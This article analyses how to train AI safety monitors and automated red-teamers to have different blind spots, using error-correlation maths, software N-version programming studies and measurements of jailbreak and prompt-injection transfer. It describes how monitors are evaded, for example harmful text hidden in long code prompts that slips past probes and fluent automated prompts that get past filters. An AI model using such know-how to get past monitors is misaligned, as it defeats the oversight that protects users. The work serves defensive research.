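# Training AI Safety Monitors and Red-Teamers to Have Different Blind Spots

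## What it means for monitors and red-teamers to fail in different places

Safety monitors are automatic checks that flag harmful requests, answers or actions of an AI system. Automated red-teamers, also called attack generators, are models trained to write test attacks against such a system so that its developer can find weaknesses before outsiders do. Developers usually run several monitors at once, following the principle of defence in depth, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes as having multiple protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. A second monitor adds little protection if it misses the same attacks as the first, and a second red-teamer adds little if it finds the same weaknesses. Research on deliberately making them differ draws on ensemble learning (combining several models into one decision), reliability engineering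 and computer security.

### Monitors and their errors

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model open to the public. The model could help a researcher develop a medicine, but Anthropic judged that it could also help someone develop a biological weapon. The company therefore added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for biology requests and answers it considers risky. When a classifier flagged something, the user's request went to a less capable model. At launch the classifiers blocked almost every biology question, so people trying to understand a symptom or a lab result got the weaker model too. Anthropic then rewrote the classifiers' rules and retrained the classifiers, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted.

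Each of those classifiers is a monitor, and a monitor can go wrong in two ways. A *miss* is a harmful input it lets through. A *false alarm* is a harmless input it flags, like the question about the lab result. Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for flagging an input. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, operators have to keep the false-alarm rate very low. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Operators with such a constraint can't eliminate misses by lowering the threshold, which is a large part of the reason to add another monitor.

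One kind of monitor, a *guard model*, is a language model trained to classify text as safe or harmful. Each check requires an extra model run. A general chat model can do the same job with a suitable prompt instead of special training, and researchers then often call it a *judge*. A *probe* is a small classifier, sometimes just a logistic regression, that reads the internal activations of the protected model. The model computes these activations anyway when it processes a text, so a probe adds almost no computation. Simple filters are cruder still. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested one that compares each action proposed by an AI agent, a program that acts through tools, with 174 text patterns.

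Operators combine these kinds of monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which a probe monitors every conversation with the protected model and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model. The decision on that traffic is then based on a weighted sum of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

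A *blind spot* is a class of harmful inputs that a monitor tends to miss. Kramár and colleagues found one in a probe they had trained on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe takes a weighted average over all the words of a prompt. It missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of those placed among whole repositories of computer code, because averaging over a very long text dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the same team prompted to do the same task, missed 9% of the short attacks and 6% of the long ones. The probe and the language model are therefore a useful pair for long prompts, even though their miss rates on short prompts are almost the same.

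A *joint miss* is a harmful input that every monitor in the set lets through. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, graded the diversity of sets of neural networks by how their failures overlap. Their levels run from the highest, where no test input makes more than one network fail, to the lowest, where some inputs make all of them fail. They defined diversity by failures on a test set, so two networks with quite different weights have none if they fail on the same inputs.

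### How often two monitors miss the same attack

Suppose that two monitors check the same input and that a flag from either one stops it. (Other rules for combining monitors exist, and they change the sums.) Write p₁ and p₂ for the shares of harmful inputs that each monitor misses. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + φ·√( p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂) )

Here φ is the *error correlation*, the ordinary correlation coefficient between two variables, one per monitor, that each equal 1 when that monitor misses and 0 otherwise. It is 0 when the misses coincide as often as they would by chance, positive when they coincide more often, and negative when they coincide less often. The formula requires no modelling assumption, because for any two variables the average of the product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. With 0-or-1 variables, the average of the product is the joint-miss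 rate, and the covariance is φ times the two standard deviations, which are √(p(1−p)) each. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) centres its analysis of stacked defences on this identity and notes that both monitors must see the same input, which they do not if one component rewrites the prompt before the next reads it.

If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, the product term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With φ = 0, both monitors miss the same 1% of attacks, which is the figure people usually have in mind when they argue for a second monitor. With φ = 0.5, both miss 5.5%, so an attack that has passed one monitor has a 55% chance of passing the other, compared with 10% if their misses were independent. The second monitor still helps, but it stops only 45% of the attacks that get past the first, compared with 90% of attacks overall. At φ ≈ −0.11, no attack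 gets past both.

That last number is the lowest possible φ here, because a joint-miss rate cannot be negative. For two monitors with the same miss rate p, where p is below one half, the minimum φ is −p/(1−p), which approaches zero as the monitors improve. The table shows the effect in joint misses per 100,000 attacks.

| Error correlation φ | Each monitor misses 10% | Each monitor misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
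| 1 (identical misses) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 5,500 | 505 |
| 0 (independent misses) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Lowest possible (−0.11 and −0.01) | 0 | 0 |

With the better pair, going from φ = 0.5 to independence removes 495 of the 505 joint misses, so negative correlation could remove at most the other ten. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, are right that it would be better still if each system succeeded wherever the other failed. For accurate monitors, though, most of the realistic gain comes from removing positive correlation.

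Yang's measurements come close to the worked example. On 560 agent actions that should have been blocked, two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. The actual rate was 5.2%, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.43. The 174-pattern filter missed 13.4% on its own, but the filter and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. At least on this collection of actions, pairing a judge with the less accurate filter left fewer misses than pairing the two judges.

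If one flag is enough to stop an input, two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless inputs will together flag 1% if they flag the same ones and 2% if they flag entirely different ones. An operator therefore wants the monitors to miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same harmless inputs. Training two monitors simply to disagree more can separate their false alarms too much relative to their misses. With three or more monitors, the φ values of the pairs no longer determine how many attacks pass all of them.

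### Random errors and searched-for errors

The quantities p₁, p₂ and φ are averages over some collection of harmful inputs, and an opponent can change the collection. Littlewood and Strigini, who were writing about systems that detect computer intrusions, give a form of the joint-miss rate that makes this visible. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that detectors A and B miss a particular attack x, and describe x in enough detail that their failures on it are independent. Then

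P(both miss) = Σ P(x)·θ_A(x)·θ_B(x)

where the sum runs over all possible attacks and P(x) is the probability that the next attack is x. The two θ functions belong to the defender. P(x) belongs to the attackers.

Suppose the 1% of test attacks that both monitors miss in the worked example are exactly the attacks written in one style. An attacker who discovers that style can use it every time, which raises the joint-miss rate from 1% to 100% with no change to either monitor. The measured miss rates of the probe for cyberattacks show the same effect. If one attack in a hundred were long, the probe would miss about 11% of attacks overall, and its weakness on long prompts would barely affect the average. If an attacker noticed that weakness and sent only long prompts, the probe would miss 88% of them.

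*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) distinguishes errors that happen by chance from errors that an opponent causes. Ordinary engineering deals with Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by bad luck. Cryptographic protocols have to run on a network that an enemy controls, which may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". An average rate is the right summary for random errors, because they are draws from a distribution, but not for errors that an opponent searches for. A failure that both the monitor and the red-teamer miss may almost never occur by chance, but that rarity doesn't reduce the risk if an opponent can find it with a few days' work.

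Recent measurements of language-model monitors support this. Yang's pattern filter missed about 6% of harmful actions on the two collections closest to what its rules targeted, and 53% on a third, from cloud computing and neighbouring fields, that the default rules did not target. This difference came from a change in inputs, with no attacker involved. Yang therefore describes the φ values as specific to those collections and warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

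Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers, against seven defences they placed around a small open model. One defence, a filter that flags text the model finds improbable, blocked every prompt that carried a known machine-optimised suffix but none of a hundred fluent prompts written by an automated search. Their guard model did much better against that search, cutting its success rate from 74% to 3%. But when they switched to an attack in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, 19% got through on a thirtieth of the search budget. A miss rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the attacker used to measure it.

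Effort is a better measure of errors that an attacker searches for. Littlewood and Strigini suggest using the time to the first successful intrusion, because attackers who know of a hole may exploit it intensively until somebody closes it. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar measure. Human red-teamers spent an estimated 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the combined probe and guard model and found one high-risk weakness, meaning an attack that drew harmful detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions. The attack worked and took 30 hours to find, though an average of one in 198,000 makes it look negligible.

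Differences between monitors can still help against an opponent, because an attack on the whole set has to get past every monitor at once, and inputs that do so may be rare and hard to find. But a low φ on a fixed test set is only indirect evidence that such inputs are rare. Estimating φ from data, and deciding how much to trust the estimate, is a separate problem.

### The mirror image for attack generators

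An attack generator searches for a monitor's failures on the defender's behalf, and it can be quite simple. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025), language models with no special training, only a prompt and feedback from earlier rounds, found repeatable failures in probes on two open models. Even attackers with 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, found new failures.

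A set of generators should together find many different weaknesses. A generator's blind spots are the classes of weakness it tends not to find, and the counterpart of a joint miss is a weakness that no generator in the set finds. Suppose a system has 100 distinct weaknesses and each of two generators finds 40. Together they find 40 if they find the same ones, 64 if their discoveries are independent, and 80 if they never find the same one.

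The joint-miss identity also applies here, with p₁ = p₂ = 0.6 as the share of weaknesses each generator overlooks. Because each generator overlooks most weaknesses, φ can fall as low as −0.67. Moving from independence to that minimum finds 16 more weaknesses, whereas accurate monitors had almost nothing to gain from going beyond independence. Deliberate specialisation is therefore a more promising goal for red-teamers than for monitors. However, nobody knows the true number of weaknesses, and the count depends on which ones are treated as distinct, since a thousand rewordings of the same trick are one weakness. Generators that share a blind spot also make the monitors they test look better than they are, because the results omit any joint miss that no generator reaches.

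Researchers have tried three main ways of training models to fail in different places. The first discourages similar errors by adding a *diversity penalty* to the training objective, which penalises a model for resembling the others. One version, *negative correlation learning*, penalises a model for deviating from the ensemble in the same direction as the other models. The second reduces *transfer* by training monitors so that an attack optimised against one does not also fool the rest. The third, *population training*, trains several attackers, several defenders or both against one another and keeps earlier versions as opponents, so that a new model has to perform well against more than its latest rival.

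## What deliberate difference can achieve in theory

Deliberately building monitors to differ takes more work than building several and hoping they differ. Reliability engineers faced the same choice with software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and combines their outputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) uses the example of a plant with two protection programs, either of which can order a shutdown. Two AI monitors are arranged the same way if either can stop an attack.

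Early practitioners hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail in statistically independent ways. Two programs that each fail once in a thousand uses would then fail together once in a million. Two mathematical models from the 1980s show why separate teams aren't enough to make failures independent, and what else might work.

### Why separately built versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, started from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. θ(x) is the share of programs that fail on input x, out of all the programs that teams might write from a given specification. For monitors, θ(x) is the share that miss attack x, out of all the monitors that one training method might produce with different random seeds or samples of training data. This share is the attack's difficulty for that method.

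Two separately built versions are two independent draws from this population. On a given input x each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Since nobody knows which input will come next, the overall rate is an average over inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the failure rate of a single version, so (E[θ])² is the joint failure rate under independence. Because the variance of θ can't be negative, separately built versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, when one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

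Suppose that four-fifths of attacks are short and the rest are long, and that training method A produces monitors that miss 5% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones. One such monitor misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% of attacks. Two such monitors both miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 2%, twice the 1% expected if their overall misses were independent. Long attacks are a fifth of the total but account for 60% of what one monitor misses and 90% of what both miss.

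The error correlation φ between two monitors from the same method is Var(θ) divided by p(1−p), where p is their miss rate. Here φ is 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11. It reaches 1 only if, for every attack, either all monitors from that method miss it or none do. The two language-model judges in Yang's tests had a φ of about 0.43. If they were two draws from one method, difficulty must have varied much more across Yang's collection of actions than it does in this example.

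A low failure rate doesn't imply independence. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input makes more than a tenth of all programs fail. A majority vote among five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, it would have cut the rate more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs, while five would have been enough under independence.

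If any single flag stops an attack, n monitors from one method all miss a fraction E[θⁿ] of attacks, where θ is the probability that a monitor from that method misses a given attack. Adding a third monitor from method A would cut the share of missed attacks from 2% to 0.55%, compared with 0.1% if the monitors missed attacks independently. More monitors from the same method never catch an attack that every monitor from that method misses.

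### What a second method changes

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers build by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate for one version from each is

P(both fail) = E[θ_A·θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

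Suppose method B produces monitors that miss 12.5% of short attacks and no long ones, so they also miss 10% overall. One A monitor and one B monitor would both miss 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.5% of attacks. That is half the rate expected if their misses were independent, and a quarter of the rate for two A monitors. The pair also does slightly better than three A monitors.

| Pair of monitors | Both miss, short attacks | Both miss, long attacks | Both miss, all attacks |
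|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.25% | 9% | 2% |
| B and B | 1.56% | 0% | 1.25% |
| A and B | 0.63% | 0% | 0.5% |

A pair that mixes two methods never does worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't have a negative average, E[θ_A·θ_B] is at most the mean of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. An operator with no reason to prefer either method should therefore mix them. Littlewood and Miller proved a related result for larger sets. For example, if five versions are divided among three methods, a split of two, two and one beats a split of three, one and one, all else equal.

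But all else is often not equal, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that a mixed pair can do worse than two versions from the better method if the other method is poor enough. In the worked example, though, B could miss up to half of the short attacks, or 40% of all attacks, before a second A monitor became the better choice, as long as B missed no long ones. This lends some support to adding a crude monitor that covers a known gap, if its false alarms are tolerable.

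The guarantee also depends on how the operator combines the outputs. Suppose three classes of attack each make up 5% of the total, and each of three monitors misses a different pair of them. Each monitor misses 10% of attacks, and no attack gets past all three. But if the operator requires two flags to stop an attack, all three classes get through, and the set misses 15%. Three identical monitors would have missed only 10%.

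Littlewood and Strigini call it *forced diversity* when developers use different methods without knowing exactly how the weaknesses will differ, and *tailored diversity* when they know what one method is bad at and choose another to cover it. Software developers rarely achieved tailored diversity, because estimating θ requires many independently written programs. Monitor developers can estimate it more easily, at least for monitors that take little compute to train. They can retrain a probe fifty times with different seeds and count how many miss each class of attack.

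The same article mentions experiments on procedures for finding software faults, in which combinations of different procedures did better than they would have if their failures were independent. Attack generators are also fault-finding procedures, so this modestly supports the idea that red-teamers benefit from specialisation more readily than monitors do.

### Experiments with human and machine programmers

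*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) tested whether real programs behave as the models predict. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and colleagues, majority votes among three versions were still about ten times more reliable on average than single versions. But some sets of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average did not guarantee the reliability of any particular set.

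Littlewood and Miller later used two sets of experimental data to estimate the covariance between difficulty functions. It was positive for the Knight–Leveson programs and negative for an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as rather contrived.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the same specification and combined 23 language models with three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the initial screening and went on to a million random tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Both programs failed at least once in 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

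Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from about 387 for single programs to about 131 for all possible triples. Much of this drop comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173. About 68% of the triples never failed, and the rest failed on about 416 inputs each, with a maximum of 419. Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures specific to one program and left those that many programs shared.

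Most of the shared failures came from a recognisable mistake. Parts of the specification ask for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. This mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal and across several agent systems. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a small group of inputs had a high θ, and changing the model or the language didn't lower it enough.

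Two other studies from 2026 help to show which kinds of difference matter. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. They measured how much of the reliability gain that independent failures would allow was actually achieved by majority voting. For three programs the results were:

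| What the three programs share or vary | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompting strategy | 41% | 44% |

The choice of model mattered most, and prompting hardly mattered, even though one of the prompts asked for unconventional solutions. If this carries over to monitors, two judges that run on the same model with different prompts are almost like two samples from the same judge. Even using different models achieved less than half of the possible gain. Quality mattered as well as difference, as the theory predicts. Sets of programs from one model were slightly more reliable in absolute terms than mixed-model sets (92% against 90%), possibly because strong models had more programs that passed the initial filter.

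In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of programs that fail only if both programs fail, which is the closer analogy to monitors where one flag is enough. They compared programs written by 14 language models with programs written by humans before such models were in common use. They measured how many times less often a pair fails than a single program. If failures were independent, this would be 1/p for programs with failure rate p.

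Pairs drawn at random from the pool of model-written programs were less reliable than they would have been if their failures were independent, on all three programming tasks. Pairs of one human program and one model-written program usually did better. On one task, with programs that fail once in 10,000 tests, two human programs failed together 168 times less often than one alone. The factor was about 3,300 for two model-written programs and about 6,300 for one of each, fairly close to the 10,000 expected under independence. Some mixed pools on this task did better than independence. On three-quarters of the task's tests, human programs failed about 43% of the time and programs from commercial models about 2.5%, so the two sources had very different difficulty functions.

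The result was much less impressive on another task, at a failure rate of one in 100,000. Mixed pairs still did better, with a factor of 407 compared with 212 for human pairs and 119 for model pairs, but independence would have given a factor of 100,000.

Almeida and colleagues also found large gains from pairing programs in different languages, such as C++ and Java. This seems at odds with the circle mistake, which appeared in all three languages. A plausible explanation is that a new language changes errors in how a program implements an idea but not errors in the idea itself. Raising the models' sampling temperature, which makes their output more random, reduced shared failures between model-written programs on two of the three tasks. It made no difference to pairs of one model-written and one human-written program, and it produced fewer programs that worked at all.

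None of these experiments involved monitors, and a program that computes a wrong answer is only roughly like a classifier that misses an attack. Yang's measurements are still consistent with their results, since the two judges shared many misses, while a judge and a pattern filter shared few.

### When attackers choose the inputs

Both models assume a fixed distribution of inputs. Eckhardt and Lee explicitly treat successive inputs as independent draws from a single distribution. Littlewood and Strigini argue that such models still apply to security, because a defender is uncertain about what attackers will try next even if the attackers are not. The formulas hold for any fixed distribution of attacks, but attackers can change the distribution.

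In the worked example, if attackers learn that long attacks often succeed against two A monitors and send nothing else, the joint-miss rate rises from 2% to 9%. Against A and B together, their best strategy is to send only short attacks, which raises the rate from 0.5% to 0.63%. The two monitors' misses are then no longer negatively correlated, since 0.63% is the product of their miss rates on short attacks. A and B still rarely miss the same attack because neither class of attack is hard for both.

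Suppose there is also a third class, making up one attack in a thousand, that A and B each miss 90% of the time. In a test on this mix, the joint-miss rate of A and B would rise from 0.5% to only 0.58%, and the pair would still look nearly four times as good as two A monitors. But an attacker who finds this class and uses only attacks from it would get past either pair 81% of the time.

If an attacker can choose freely, what matters is the maximum of θ_A(x)·θ_B(x) over all attacks, not its average. To keep that maximum low, at least one monitor must be good at catching each attack, including attacks too rare to affect a measured φ. Training that only reduces average correlation may not improve detection of the attacks that both monitors find hard. Tailored diversity can target those attacks if the developers know which ones they are.

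Even this maximum is too optimistic for a deployed pair, because θ is an average over all the monitors that a method might have produced. After training, a monitor with a fixed threshold and no randomness either always misses a particular attack or always catches it. An attacker who can test attacks on the deployed pair therefore needs to find only one that both monitors miss.

There is also some evidence that failures coincide on unusual inputs. Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary tests from edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. The share of program pairs that failed together significantly more often than chance would predict rose from 66% on ordinary tests to 72% on edge cases. The study had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary tests per problem, which makes overlap easier to detect, so the overlap itself may not have been stronger. Still, the result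 gives no reason to expect models to fail more independently on edge cases, where attackers are likely to look.

Most such models also assume that the teams developing the versions work in rigorous isolation, as Salako and Strigini (2013) note in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*. Without isolation, two versions are no longer independent draws even on a given input, and multiplying θ_A(x) by θ_B(x) can underestimate the probability that both fail. Two guard models may lack this isolation because they start from the same pretrained model or learn from the same labelled examples. Suppose that, whatever the later training, half of the available pretrained models lead to a guard model that misses a certain attack and the other half lead to one that catches it. Two guard models would both miss the attack with a probability of 25% if their starting points were chosen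 independently at random, but 50% if they shared a randomly chosen starting point.

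## How much current models already fail together

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and go through similar later training, so they may share blind spots even if they weren't built from the same pretrained model. The size of this overlap limits how much anyone could gain by training monitors to differ. Some researchers have measured this overlap by checking whether a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, also works on other models. Others have compared the mistakes that models make on ordinary questions.

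### Jailbreaks that work on several models

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from each model. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it contained. A jailbreak's *strength* against a model is its average score over the ten responses, and its *success* is the highest of the ten. For nearly a fifth of prompts, the ten scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1, so a test with a single response would often miss a jailbreak that works.

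To compare how two models represent text, the researchers ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in the same model. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating the activations doesn't change it. Since all the prompts are harmless, it also doesn't depend on how the models refuse.

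Angell and colleagues then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another. They measured the probability that a jailbreak that succeeds on the second model is stronger on the first than a jailbreak that fails on the second. This probability is 0.5 if strength on the first model doesn't help predict success on the second. It was always high for very similar models and ranged from low to high for dissimilar ones, although the relationship between similarity and this probability was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. In Littlewood and Miller's model, the difficulty functions of similar models therefore have positive covariance, because jailbreaks that are hard for one model to resist tend to be hard for similar models too.

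Similar models might share jailbreaks for some other reason, such as similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues also tested what happens when models are made more similar. They trained one model, the student, to imitate the responses of another, the teacher, to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added 5,120 examples of the student's own refusals to preserve its safeguards, and never showed it how the teacher responds to harmful requests. They did this for three pairs, each with models from two different families. The similarity of Gemma-2 27B and its student Qwen-2.5 14B rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since few pairs in the original comparison were above 0.5. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more successful on the teacher, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new ones optimised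 against the students.

Training on harmless data can therefore change how similar two models are. Two guard models trained on text from the same large model might acquire common weaknesses even if none of that text is about attacks. But the experiment doesn't isolate similarity as the cause of transfer, because imitation changes many things about a student model at once, and transfer did not closely follow the measured similarity during training.

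The distillation result also doesn't show that training two models to be less similar would reduce the jailbreaks they share. The study didn't test this. Such training would make the models more like the dissimilar pairs, some of which still shared many jailbreaks. It could also make both models worse, if part of what they share is a good representation of language. The distillation evidence covers only three pairs and one group of training settings, all with chat models that refuse requests rather than monitors that classify them.

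### Transfer between strong and weak models

Attacks often transfer more easily from one model to another than in the reverse direction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in emails, files or web pages that the agents read. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

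The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. These rates are close to the highest one could expect, because many attacks fail when repeated even on the model they originally beat. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Participants could reuse successful attacks on other models, which probably inflates these rates but doesn't obviously explain why attacks transferred better from robust models to vulnerable ones than the other way round.

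*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that hidden instructions that hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked other models in 82.5% of cases on average, compared with 39.1% for those that hijacked DeepSeek-R1. The attacks that work on GPT-5, the strongest model, are roughly a subset of those that work on weaker ones.

If monitors are nested in this way, adding a weaker one to a stronger one catches no additional attacks. Suppose monitor A misses 1% of attacks, monitor B misses 10%, and B misses everything that A misses. The joint-miss rate is 1%, the same as for A alone. Yet φ is only about 0.30, the highest value possible with these miss rates. A moderate φ between a strong monitor and a weak one can therefore mean that the weak one misses everything the strong one misses.

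Defenders can also use transfer from strong models to weak ones. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large models and gave them to six small models of 125 million to one billion parameters. Transfer varied with the small model and the attack method. But the small models almost never gave an unsafe response to a harmless prompt, whereas many jailbreaks produced at least a few unsafe responses in twenty tries.

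Cai and colleagues turned this shared weakness into a monitor. A small model drafts twenty responses to a prompt, a guard model checks each one, and the system blocks the prompt if more than 15% are unsafe. Because the small model fails where the large one does, the guard model can detect the failure before the large model responds. Compared with the same guard model reading only the prompt, the monitor reduced misses by 57% for attacks with machine-optimised suffixes but by only 8% for fluent prompts from an automated search. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%. An attacker who knows about the monitor would look for prompts that affect only the large model, but Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models divide text into different units.

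### Where transfer fails

Many attacks that work on one model fail on others. The most transferable method compared in *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of jailbreaks, succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that attacks developed on larger open models often worked on smaller ones, but average success rates on two Claude models were about 16% or lower. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen but worked on none of the closed models tested.

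However, low transfer to a strong model is weak evidence that its blind spots are different. Few attacks work on such a model, so a random pick from the attacks that worked on another model would probably fail on it anyway. Finding two models that are about equally vulnerable, but to different attacks, would be more informative.

Text jailbreaks transfer between language models, but two teams found that image jailbreaks don't transfer between models that accept both images and text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) later proposed that this is because attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representations can transfer only if the two models' representations line up.

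A simple case shows why attacks on inputs can transfer between models when attacks on internal representations mostly don't. One model computes the score w·r(x), where r(x) is its internal representation of input x, a list of H numbers, and w is a list of weights. A second model uses the representation Q⁻¹r(x), where Q is a rotation, and the weights Qᵀw. The rotations cancel, so both models give every input the same score, and any change to the input affects both scores equally. But if an attacker adds δ directly to each model's representation, the first score changes by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ). If Q is random and δ is chosen to change the first score as much as possible for its size, the change in the second score is zero on average and typically about 1/√H as large as the change in the first. With H = 4,096, that is less than 2%.

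Experiments on language models were consistent with this. The team optimised *soft prompts*, lists of numbers fed directly into a model in place of words. These broke the model they were made for but almost never broke other models. By contrast, text attacks optimised on two image-and-text models worked on 14 others at rates from 0% to 100%, with some sign of higher rates on models built from the same language model. On this account, images behave more like soft prompts than like text because a separate component converts them into internal representations before they reach the language model.

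Outsiders normally attack a monitor through its input, so if two monitors compute the same function, the same inputs will fool both, even if their internals differ. The two models in the rotation example share every text attack, which fits with the score of 1 they would get on the similarity measure that Angell and colleagues used.

### Shared mistakes on ordinary questions

People select jailbreaks because they work. Studies of ordinary questions avoid this selection and cover far more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%,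 compared with about 13% for random picks. Some of the excess agreement must come from tempting wrong answers, which would attract any two models or people.

More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike. For the 71 models, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average will agree on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer adds only 2 points. On the larger collection, accuracy adds about 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared architecture 8.

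Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

The 60% figure doesn't apply to monitors. A monitor gives one of only two verdicts, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree. The important quantity is how often they are wrong together.

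Forecasting questions with yes-or-no outcomes come closer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gave 568 such questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, even though each model came from a different company. Some of the questions had resolved before the models finished training, so the models might have known the answers. Removing the 27% of questions where this seemed likely left the average almost unchanged, at 0.78. Spiro contrasts this with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters.

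These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters' guesses are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, the guesses have a standard deviation of 0.25, and half of the outcomes are yes. The outcome adds a shared variance of 0.25 to both forecasters' errors, and the guesses add 0.0625 to each separately. The correlation between their errors is then 0.25/0.3125, or 0.8, even though their guesses are unrelated. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figures use the same definition of error. Correlating misses on harmful inputs alone avoids the problem, because the right verdict is then always the same.

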